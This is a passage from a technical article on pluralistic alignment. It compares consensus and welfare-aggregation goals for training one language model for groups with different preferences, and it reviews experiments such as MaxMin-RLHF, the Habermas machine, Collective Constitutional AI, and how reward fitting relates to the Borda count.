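Raising $q$ makes the aggregation goal less sensitive to group size. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the solution moves from (0.95, 0.55) at $q = 1$ to (0.84, 0.66) at $q = 2$ and (0.78, 0.72) at $q = 5$. In the limit as $q$ goes to infinity, the formula equals the largest squared distance of any group, regardless of the weights, and the solution is (0.75, 0.75).

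The match between consensus and aggregation with a very large $q$ depends on the two objectives trading off at an equal rate. In the earlier variant where harmlessness plus three times humour can be at most 3, the consensus policy is (0.9, 0.7), with shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.3, while minimising the largest shortfall gives (0.75, 0.75), where both are 0.25. The distance to the overlap counts both shortfalls, so a large reduction in one can justify a small increase in the other. The largest shortfall depends only on the worst-served group. With equal weights, aggregation at $q = 1$ gives the same policy as consensus here, and raising $q$ moves the aggregation policy away from it.

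The two measures can't drift far apart, though. If no group is further than $\delta$ from its target set, raising every reward by $\delta$ would satisfy them all, because every group accepts more of any objective. With $m$ objectives, that move has length $\sqrt{m}\,\delta$, and therefore

$$\max_n d\big(S(\pi), W^{(n)}\big) \;\le\; d\Big(S(\pi), \bigcap_n W^{(n)}\Big) \;\le\; \sqrt{m}\,\max_n d\big(S(\pi), W^{(n)}\big).$$

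With two objectives, minimising the largest shortfall gives a policy that is at most about 1.41 times as far from the overlap as the consensus policy is.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and the worst-served group

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the problem of aligning one model with different types of user to a dispute between John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or values. He argued that they would allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off. His reasons were that they would have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position, that they would care little about gains above an assured minimum, and that other rules might leave them with a life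 they could not accept.

Harsanyi had been using a similar thought experiment since the 1950s, but his chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, which means choosing the highest average. If 90% of users care about harmlessness and the rest about humour, the chooser expects a reward of 1.35 from (1.5, 0) and 0.75 from (0.75, 0.75).

In a 1975 critique, Harsanyi objected that a person who always guarded against the worst case would turn down a good job in another city because the flight there might crash. He also objected that the rule puts no limit on what others must give up. He imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Favouring the worst-off would mean treating the cancer patient, who would gain only a few months. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the last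 example, where moving from (0.9, 0.7) to (0.75, 0.75) takes 0.15 from the harmlessness group and gives the humour group 0.05. The rule would also recommend an equalising trade in which the loss was a hundred times the gain.

Rawls replied that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. He also measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunities, not by satisfaction. Harsanyi answered that he saw no reason for moral principles to change with the number of people involved. His assumption of equal chances is also open to challenge, since not knowing the odds isn't the same as knowing that they are even.

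If Rawls's restriction is right, his argument gives little support to a max-min rule for humour in a chatbot. It might give more support to one for something like poorer students' access to information about grants. Much of the protection for small groups in this example comes from the thresholds and requires no special concern for the worst-off. If neither group values reward above 1, Harsanyi's chooser would pick (1, 0.5) over (1.5, 0), because neither group values the extra harmlessness.

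### When a good average hides bad responses

Both goals measure a policy by its expected rewards. Suppose a model has two responses to a prompt, scoring (2, 0) and (0, 2), and gives each half the time. Its average is (1, 1), which meets both groups' thresholds of 1. This is a perfect result under both goals, although neither response is acceptable to both groups. A model that always gave a response scoring (0.9, 0.9) would rank lower, at a distance of 0.14 from the overlap.

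Researchers who study decisions with several objectives call the utility of the average outcome "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility of single outcomes "expected scalarised returns". These two ways of judging agree when utility is a weighted sum of the objectives and can disagree otherwise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends the first for a policy that the same person uses many times, because good and bad outcomes even out. A patient who undergoes a treatment only once won't experience the average outcome and should use the second.

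Chatbot users can be in either position. Someone who chats with a model every day may be content with a mixture of sober and funny replies, but someone who asks once about a drug overdose may depend on that one reply. The expected rewards also average over different prompts. A model could score (2, 0) on medical questions and (0, 2) on requests for limericks. That might suit everyone, but its expected rewards would be the same as those of the model that alternates at random.

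Sometimes both kinds of judgment matter at once. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe a company that has to assign three workers to three toxic tasks each day for a month. Rotating the tasks keeps everyone's long-run exposure similar. But on a day at the most toxic task, the least skilled worker would receive a dose of about 56, well above the dose of around 25 at which immediate harm rises most steeply in their model. They argue that existing methods make planners choose one timescale, when a responsible employer would consider all of them. A language model's trainer has a similar problem if users can tolerate an uneven sense of humour but a single dangerous answer can do lasting damage.

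Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) report direct evidence of this problem in language models in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and call it "safety compensation". They give each response a cost and count any response above zero as unsafe. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit on average cost despite the unsafe response. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met such a limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not make it safer. Their method counts only costs above zero, so very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. It reduced the number of unsafe responses.

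A similar change would work for target sets. The trainer could measure each response's distance from the overlap and then average the distances. The alternating model would score 1, since each of its responses falls 1 short on one objective, and the steady model would still score 0.14. However, distance is not a weighted sum of a response's rewards, so the trainer could no longer use the computational shortcut of combining specialists.

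### Groups that want opposite things

The groups share one reward for each objective, so they can disagree about how much humour matters, but not about which of two responses is funnier or whether funnier is better. If one response scores higher than another on every objective, no group can prefer the second.

The method for learning each group's weights shows what can go wrong. A group compares two responses and names the objective on which they differ most. Xiong and Singh model the probability that it names objective $i$ as proportional to

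$$\exp\big(\alpha_i\,|r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)|\big),$$

and choose the weights $\alpha_i$ that best explain the group's answers. The absolute value removes the direction of the difference. A group that couldn't stand jokes might name humour again and again, and the method would then give it a high weight on humour. The resulting target set would ask for more jokes.

The remedy is to give opposed wishes separate objectives. A trainer could add a reward for seriousness and give each group the objective it wants. The seriousness reward would equal 1.5 minus the humour reward, so the two would always sum to 1.5, as in the two-group example. For qualities that groups define differently, such as harmlessness in the pet prompt, the trainer would need a separate reward for each group's definition. The framework allows this but loses much of its appeal, because groups no longer share comparison data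 and the trainer has to know each annotator's group.

### Preserving disagreement in proportion

A trainer may decide not to look for a compromise between opposed groups. A proportional model instead matches each view's share of the responses to its share of the population. In the example with a 90% majority, it would give a purely harmless response nine times in ten and a purely humorous one otherwise, for average rewards of (1.35, 0.15). The small group's average reward is lower than under either goal, but a tenth of the responses are exactly what it wants.

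The simplest version trains a model to reproduce the distribution of answers in a survey. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a small Llama model and questions from American opinion polls. On questions not seen in training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. A second model, trained on answers collected for the game show *Family Feud*, improved at predicting what people say but lost creative ability.

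*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can match the overall distribution of answers while systematically misrepresenting particular groups. For example, the model could give the right share of conservative answers overall but attribute them to the wrong people when asked to speak for a group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds that mirroring a population may amplify its biases.

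Surveys cover only questions that somebody has asked, and alignment data usually consist of comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, look for proportionality in comparisons without knowing who made them. They begin with a near-tie between two responses, where RLHF without a KL penalty always produces the slightly more popular one and a tiny change in opinion can flip the result completely. Their requirement, population-proportional alignment, treats everyone with the same favourite response as a group. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population, the policy must produce its favourite $y_k$ with probability

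$$\pi(y_k) \ge \alpha\, w_k,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ means exact proportionality.

Comparisons don't reveal the shares, but they do limit them. If only 30% of people prefer response A to response B, A can be the favourite of at most 30%. Kim and colleagues take the lowest such figure for each response, $u_i$, and make the response's probability proportional to it. The 60-voter election from the discussion of the Kemeny rule shows how this works:

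| Candidate | Weakest head-to-head result ($u_i$) | Probability under the method | True share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25 of 60 | 36% | 38% |
| b | 27 of 60 | 39% | 32% |
| c | 18 of 60 | 26% | 30% |

Every group receives at least $1/\sum_i u_i$ of its proportional share. That minimum is 86% here, and candidate c's supporters receive exactly that much. With only two responses, every group receives exactly its proportional share.

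The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among $M$ responses. Half of them might rank the responses in one order and half in the reverse order, so that two responses are each the favourite of half the people, but the comparisons don't show which two. Any policy must give some response a probability of at most $1/M$, and that response might be one of the favourites. A method that uses only these comparisons therefore can't guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share, which is 20% with ten responses.

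The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a true share of $w_k$ cannot push its favourite's probability above $(1+w_k)/2$. This limit is loose, at 55% for a group with a 10% share. But in a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, misreporting raised a favourite's probability by an average of only 0.06 under RLHF and less than 0.001 under one version of the new method.

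The main drawback of proportionality is that the model's choices are less popular overall. In the film test, RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but some groups never saw their favourite. The most proportional version gave every group at least 49% of its share but won only 60% of comparisons. A setting lets the trainer adjust the balance between popularity and proportionality, but no method can guarantee proportionality and also always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote.

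Kim and colleagues' results for language models are weaker. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to name favourite colours for 1,000 simulated people. The worst-served group got only 9% of its share, though it got almost nothing under Direct Preference Optimization. They also tested a set of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 to supply the comparisons and classify the responses. There the figure rose from 38% to 50% for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 13% to 14% for groups that differed in expertise. These experiments show that the method can run on a language model, but they don't test it on disagreements between real groups of people.

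Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead preserve disagreement by training several reward models, each with its own weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If people split 60–40, a single model that ranks the majority's choice higher is off by 40 percentage points. Two models match the split exactly if one has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the majority's choice higher, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks the minority's choice higher. Each reward model then trains its own policy, and the system can sample one policy for each request, show users several answers or let them choose.

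The number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. They tested this on four datasets, three of them with human verdicts, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Two to four reward models often had a lower error than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, so the advantage of using several models is that they provide different rankings from which to train policies.

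Proportionality is dangerous if some people want something harmful. Halpern and colleagues prove that a trainer can remove reward models that disagree with people unusually often and still keep the set roughly calibrated, but the guarantee is loose. If the typical error starts at one percentage point, removing models that disagree with people more than about five times as often as the best possible model could raise it to 26 points. They suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a calibrated mixture for highly contested or sensitive questions.

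The reward models also don't correspond to actual groups. Suppose 60% of people prefer a joke in reply to one prompt and 60% prefer a short answer to another. The comparisons are the same whether or not the two majorities are the same people, so a calibrated set may include a combination of views that nobody holds. The method needs several people's judgments of each pair, which many datasets lack, and the trainer must train and store a separate policy for every reward model.

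## What have experiments with language models found?

Xiong and Singh ran the most direct test of the consensus goal themselves. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and two simulated groups. Each group was a set of numbers (its weights for the objectives, its exponent and its threshold), not real people. They scored each model by the distance from its reward vector to the region that both groups accept, so lower was better. They compared their projection method with a max-min variant under five weightings.

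The projection method came closer to the target in three of the five weightings when the objectives were harmlessness and humour, and in four when they were harmlessness and helpfulness. This is a small lead, because if each comparison were a coin toss, the method would win at least three out of five half the time and at least four about one time in five. The scoring also favours the projection method, which is built to minimise the distance to the target, while a max-min rule optimises something slightly different.

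Another problem with the second test is that one of its two groups had a threshold of 0. A target set contains only reward vectors with no negative entries, and the power mean of such a vector is never below 0. This group therefore accepts everything the other group could accept, and removing it would leave the overlap unchanged. The experiment effectively had one group, and its distances almost exactly match those in Xiong and Singh's single-group test. That leaves three wins out of five as the only evidence that the method helps when two groups both want something.

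The February 2025 preprint includes a formula, an algorithm and a proof for the aggregation goal, but no experiment. Xiong and Singh published a later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In its abstract, they say the method can serve either goal but mention no test of aggregation. Evidence about aggregation therefore has to come from other methods that average the groups' utilities or protect whichever group does worst.

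### Max-min training with simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues had tested max-min training in a larger set of experiments a year earlier, in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They began with GPT-2, a small early language model, and film reviews from IMDb. One simulated group, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, always preferred the more positive text, while the other group preferred the shorter one. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive texts without keeping them short, while the max-min model wrote texts that were both positive and short. These preferences conflict only mildly, since a review can easily be both.

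Their second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups with different tastes. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following prompts that described what each group liked. The training data didn't label each simulated user's group, but it did record who had made each choice, which made it possible to cluster the users. The training procedure started with two reward models, assigned each user to the one that better explained their choices, retrained each reward model on its own users, and repeated. After four rounds, every user was in the right cluster.

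Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the policy in steps, each time raising the expected reward of the group that was worst off. For comparison, they trained models on a single reward, using data in which one group outnumbered the other by up to ten to one. For one pair of groups, the single reward's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% with equal numbers to 42% at ten to one, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy for the larger group rose only from 67% to 72%.

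GPT-4 also judged each model's answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates, averaged over the three pairs of groups.

| Training | Win rate by the larger group's taste | Win rate by the smaller group's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
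| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The smaller group gains almost 12 percentage points between the bottom row and the top one, but nearly two thirds of that gain comes from having equal numbers of users in each group, without the max-min rule. The max-min model's reward models also seem to have come from evenly split users, so the second row is the fair comparison. The max-min model's advantage over that row is about four points. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a typical sampling error of about seven points, so even an average over three pairs can't establish a difference of this size.

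The larger group didn't lose anything, which is odd, because if two groups want different things from one model, helping one should leave the other worse off. Either these tastes were easy to satisfy together, or GPT-4 was partly rewarding answers that were better in general. In both cases, we learn more from the experiment about neglect of small groups than about how to settle conflicts between groups. The experiment does test the general behaviour of a trained model, which is what both goals are about. It also supports a point from the worked examples, that deciding whether to count groups or people can matter more than the choice of welfare formula.

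Later work looked for easier ways to train such models. Wang and colleagues wrote that max-min training and training on a weighted sum both have "notable practical limitations". They proposed pooling specialist models, as described earlier.

### One model for five countries

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), by Ramesh and colleagues, applies the worst-case idea to losses instead of rewards. A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts which responses that group prefers. The method keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever the model does badly on one of that group's comparisons. Each comparison changes the model in proportion to its group's weight, so training gradually focuses on the groups with the highest losses. In welfare economics terms, this minimises malfare with an infinite exponent. That makes it similar to the aggregation goal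 at very large $q$, except that the loss isn't a distance from a threshold.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with answers to international opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The number of questions per country ranged from 309 (China) to 712 (Japan). For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and another answer, picked at random, as the rejected one. Averaged over five runs, their method gave the worst-served country a lower loss and a higher accuracy than the same training without group weights, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. Before this stage of training, the model was already worst at predicting answers from the two countries that received more weight.

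These are real people's opinions, unlike the simulated tastes in the earlier experiments. Even so, the set-up leaves out most of the conflict. The group is part of the prompt, so the model can give a Nigerian answer to one prompt and a Japanese answer to another, and no country has to accept a compromise. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the policy that is best for the worst-off group is therefore the one ordinary training would find, because each group's answers can be optimised separately. Any benefit from training for the worst-off group must come from the limits of a small model with limited data, which can't learn all five countries equally well. The survey labels also remove disagreement within each country, since an answer chosen by 40% of Egyptians counts as Egypt's view if no other answer was more popular.

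In simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, when two groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size removed much of the problem. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, that weighting did nothing, and only the method that responded to losses helped. The researchers say their approach has no significant advantage over standard training when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

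A trainer can also aggregate earlier, by combining the annotators' judgments on each pair of responses into a single label before training starts. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four voting rules for doing this: majority vote, the Borda count, Condorcet's method and Copeland's method, which scores each option by its net number of head-to-head wins. The annotators were four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels and tested it on 200 pairs where the annotators had largely agreed. The four trained models chose the preferred response in 78.5%, 78.5%, 79.5% and 81.5% of cases, so the highest and lowest scores differed by six pairs.

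This limited result is unsurprising. When there are only two responses to choose from, majority rule is the only rule that meets the conditions of May's theorem, so the four rules can differ only in how they handle ties and multiple criteria. Voting theory has little to offer when the training data consist of isolated pairs.

Pan and colleagues' own method did better, at 85.5%. It records how strongly annotators prefer a response and gives less weight to those who are out of line with the rest. With four annotators, its settings give about 7% of the weight to whoever is furthest from the consensus, instead of 25%. That is sensible if the odd one out has made a mistake. If the odd one out belongs to a minority group, the method pushes the label towards the majority, which is the opposite of what either goal is meant to do. (Training then uses the strength of the preference, so a divided panel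 at least produces a weaker signal.)

### Consensus statements for real groups

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to judge compromises, which none of the experiments described so far did. They divided 3,211 participants in Britain into 746 groups of four or five and gave each group political questions, such as whether to renationalise the railways. The model drafted consensus statements based on everyone's opinions, and the participants rated the statements on a seven-point scale.

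Bakker and colleagues first trained the Chinchilla model to write good statements, using earlier drafts that participants had rated highly for quality. They then trained a reward model to predict how much a person with a given written opinion would agree with a given statement. For each new question, the first model wrote 16 candidates, the reward model scored every candidate for every person, and a social welfare function turned these scores into a ranking. The group received the top-ranked candidate. Aggregation therefore determined which statement was selected but didn't alter the general behaviour of the model that wrote the candidates.

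With the average as the welfare function, the system's statements won more than 70% of comparisons with statements from the same model without this training. They also got higher ratings from the least satisfied group member, although the system wasn't set up to maximize that rating. Participants preferred the best of its statements to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. This last comparison is a bit unfair to the humans, who were stating their own views and not looking for common ground.

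About half of the questions divided the group answering them. For 41% of these, everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with at least one of the system's statements. If each person's target set consists of the statements they at least somewhat agree with, then the target sets overlapped in at least 41% of the cases where people had started on different sides. This is encouraging, because the consensus goal is most attractive when such an overlap exists. In the other cases, either the system missed a statement that everyone would have accepted or no such statement existed, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

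Some of the agreement could have come from bland statements that anyone would accept. To check this, Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld one or two people's opinions from the model without telling the group. Those people agreed with the statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions the model had read, but rated the statements' quality about the same. So the statements reflected the particular opinions the model had read, at least to some extent.

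A separate experiment compared three welfare functions: the average, the product and the minimum of the predicted scores. None of them produced statements that did best by its own standard, as each should have. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for their average score pleased the least satisfied member more than statements chosen for their minimum score, which is the reverse of what should have happened.

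Bakker and colleagues think that the average may have much the same effect as the other functions. One person's strong dislike of a statement also lowers the average in a group of five, and a statement that wins that person over will often suit the others. All 16 candidates also came from a model that had learned to write consensus statements, so few of them may have pleased four people at the expense of the fifth.

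Prediction errors are another likely cause. If the reward model's error for each person is typically one point and the errors are independent, the error in the average of five people is about 0.45 points. The minimum depends on a single prediction, so when one person clearly dissents, the full one-point error remains. A rule that is better in principle can therefore choose worse statements when it relies on predicted rewards. Cousins's analysis of welfare and malfare points to the same difficulty, which is a concern for any use of max-min or a large $q$ with learned rewards.

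This null result comes from the only direct comparison of welfare functions here that involved real people, but it is hard to generalize to training a model for everyone. Each group had at most five members, so a lone dissenter had at least a fifth of the weight in the average. In a population of millions, a minority can have far less weight, so the welfare functions' results could differ much more.

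### The Habermas machine and the power to block a statement

DeepMind researchers developed this approach further in the Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler and colleagues described in the journal *Science* in 2024. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains how it chooses a statement. A language model writes 16 candidates, and a second model predicts how each member of the group would rank them. The Schulze rule, a voting method that elects any candidate who beats all the others head to head, selects a winner. The machine repeats this until it has four winners. The group's members then rank those four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement.

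Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in a citizens' assembly and found that members' views moved closer together after they used it. The minority's opinions also had a noticeable influence on the final statements. The members read, voted and reconsidered, a process that a chatbot giving everyone the same answer doesn't offer. The shift in their views is therefore weak evidence of whether chatbot users would accept a compromise they had no part in.

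The machine is also neither a consensus method nor an aggregation method in Xiong and Singh's sense, because it relies on majorities. Chooi and colleagues object that minorities had influence only on average across the experiments, and that the Schulze rule itself doesn't guarantee it. In their example, a language model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone is indifferent among the neutral statements, the insult wins under the rule.

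They propose a standard called the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. The smaller the coalition, the larger that share must be. For instance, 30% of the voters can block any statement that they all rank below more than 70% of the alternatives. In the example, 49% of the voters can block the insult because they prefer 99% of the alternatives to it, which exceeds the required 51%. A group with 1% of the voters can block only statements that its members all rank below more than 99% of the alternatives. This standard falls between the consensus goal, which ignores the size of groups, and a size-weighted average.

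A simple procedure finds a statement that meets this standard, or comes close. It collects a random sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes the remaining statement that this voter likes least. The last statement left wins. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements and voters needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it can be large. Their formula requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many votes to be 95% sure that no coalition could block the winner once ten percentage points are subtracted from the coalition's strength.

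In simulations, 20 statements and 20 voters were enough. Using descriptions of imaginary Americans, Chooi and colleagues had the model gpt-5-mini write a statement for each of 100 voters and rank all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. They scored the chosen statement by how much strength coalitions would have to lose before none could block it, so zero is best. On abortion, a veto method related to the one above scored 0.001 on average, the Borda count 0.008, the Schulze rule 0.011 and plurality voting 0.087. Plurality did worse than a statement picked at random on all six topics, presumably because a few people's favourite statement can be intolerable to many others. The veto method was bound to do well on a measure designed around vetoes, so the ranking of the other rules is more informative.

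A language model was also asked to write a common-ground statement itself. The table shows the scores on abortion for the mixed population and for a population of conservatives.

| How the statement was produced | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes by 20 voters | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Written by a model that knew only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Written from 20 voters' statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
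| Written from statements and rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Written from descriptions of the voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Picked at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The model's statements were hard to block when the voters were mixed, but most were easier to block than a random choice when the voters were conservative, even if the model had been given those voters' own statements and rankings. Abortion was the worst case. On the other five topics, statements written from the conservative voters' own words were harder for them to block than a random choice. The model's statements seem to have reflected a default middle position, adjusted only partly towards these voters. If real people show the same pattern, a trainer can't assume that a model which sounds balanced is near the overlap of the groups' target sets. But every voter here was simulated by a language model, so the figures may reflect how gpt-5-mini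 portrays conservatives.

### Writing for the least satisfied person

The systems above all write complete statements and then choose among them. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while the statement is being written. They represent each person by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that is given that person's opinion, and treat the probability this copy assigns to a text as the person's utility. A search procedure extends several partial statements one token at a time and keeps those with the highest utility for the least satisfied person (the max-min rule). In their small illustration, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. A statement in favour of clean energy "with a diverse portfolio" has utilities of 0.56 and 0.63 for the two people, while one that prioritises solar has utilities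 of 0.49 and 0.14, so the max-min rule picks the first.

Blair and Larson tried this on three questions from the Habermas machine's data. They measured each statement by its perplexity for the least satisfied person, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that person's model was choosing between at each step. The search's statements averaged 2.9 (lower is better), compared with 6.4 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.7 for a version of the Habermas machine built on the same Llama model, and 15.7 for the original machine's statements.

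The search optimised the same measure that Blair and Larson used for the comparison, with the same Llama model doing the scoring, which may partly explain why these gaps look large. The original machine's statements came from Chinchilla, and Llama may assign lower probabilities to them simply because of their style. No participant rated any of the new statements, and a predictable sentence can score well for everyone without addressing anything they care about. In a separate check, Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written their views on abortion and rated five statements each. The model's probabilities were positively correlated with the ratings, and more so when the model was given more of the person's opinion, but Blair and Larson call the correlation somewhat low.

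The experiment shows that a search can raise the least satisfied person's score much further than choosing among a few drafts can. This may partly explain why Bakker and colleagues saw no difference between welfare functions, since they chose among only 16 drafts. No one yet knows whether the least satisfied person would notice the improvement.

Blair and Larson also consider lotteries over statements, which are closer to a policy in the sense used for the two goals. They show that the lottery with the highest product of expected utilities is stable in the sense that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. In simulations with 81 possible statements, the single statement with the highest total utility lacked this stability, and coalitions had more to gain by rejecting it as preferences became more polarised.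 The argument for the product over the average is mathematical, and the simulations only illustrate it.

### Rules chosen by the public

Collective Constitutional AI came closer to combining real public input with the training of a general-purpose model. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the project in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described it in 2024. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's proposals. Polis identified opinion groups among the participants, and the organisers used its score for agreement between groups to select rules with broad support across them. They edited these rules into a constitution, a written list of principles, and trained a model to follow it.

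Huang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic wrote. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused to answer.

Unlike the work on consensus statements, this experiment tested how a trained model behaves in general. The results suggest that trainers can use rules with cross-group support without making the model less capable. But the participants agreed on principles, which are easier to agree on than responses. Nearly everyone might support a rule that a chatbot should be fair and then disagree about which of two answers is fairer. The evaluation compared the two models on standard tests. It didn't measure whether members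 of each opinion group found the new model's responses acceptable, which is what the consensus goal is meant to improve.

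## What has comparison data already decided before either goal is applied?

Both goals start from rewards, which trainers usually learn by pooling many people's comparisons. Pooling is itself a vote, and it settles some disagreements before anyone applies a target set or power mean. Xiong and Singh's method involves one such vote for each objective, because all groups share that objective's reward. If people disagree about which response does less harm, for example, the fitted reward ranks one above the other, and applying either goal doesn't change that ranking.

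### Fitting a reward counts votes

Suppose the prompt about physically disciplining a pet has three possible responses. Response A lists some methods, B gives a warning followed by milder methods, and C refuses. Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
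|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (list) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (warning) | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| C (refusal) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both others by majority vote, but B has the highest total. Dividing each total by two gives the Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random other candidate. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, provided that each response has its own freely adjustable reward and the trainer knows the true shares for every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

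The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to any one reward must leave the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a random candidate. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is how often the model predicts that $y$ will win, and it is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

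In the example, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A will beat B in 42% of comparisons, but the true figure is 60%. If the starting model gave all three responses equal probability, a policy with $\beta = 10$ would produce B about 95% of the time. If the annotators had never seen a refusal, the same procedure would give A the higher reward, and the policy would produce A about 98% of the time.

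In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern of preferences on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using three colours in place of the three responses. They simulated 2,048 comparisons and ran standard RLHF with little constraint keeping the model near its starting point. The model named the colour in B's position almost every time. When they removed the third colour, it switched to the majority's favourite.

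Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the first result counterintuitive, but it can be defended because nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and they mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. In effect, the rule treats the number of responses someone ranks between two others as a sign of how strongly that person prefers one to the other. But this number depends on which responses are in the pool. In this example, B wins only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the candidates, and the trainer's sampling settings determine that share.

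Real datasets often have only two responses to each prompt, and with two candidates the Borda count picks the majority winner. But a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so a similar contest probably takes place between types of response, such as lists, warnings and refusals.

The result changes again if trainers replace the verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice, a common step that looks like routine data cleaning. Every share in the table becomes 1 or 0, so the totals count head-to-head wins. This is Copeland's rule, and it reverses the ranking of A and B, electing A with two wins to B's one.

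Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer a refusal to a warning, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would lead with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives annotators this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Near-copies of a response

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes differences between social choice and RLHF that affect how familiar voting theorems apply. For example, an election has a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF a language model generates the responses that annotators compare, and it may write the same answer many times in slightly different words.

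Suppose the model produces four versions of the warning, one list and one refusal, and that annotators choose at random between versions of the same answer. The list now has a Borda score of 0.60 and each warning has 0.58, so the list overtakes the warning, although nobody's opinion has changed. This happens because a larger share of each warning's comparisons are now against other versions of the warning, and a smaller share are against the refusal, which it always beats. With the same opinions, four versions of the list would also put the list ahead, by 0.54 to 0.52.

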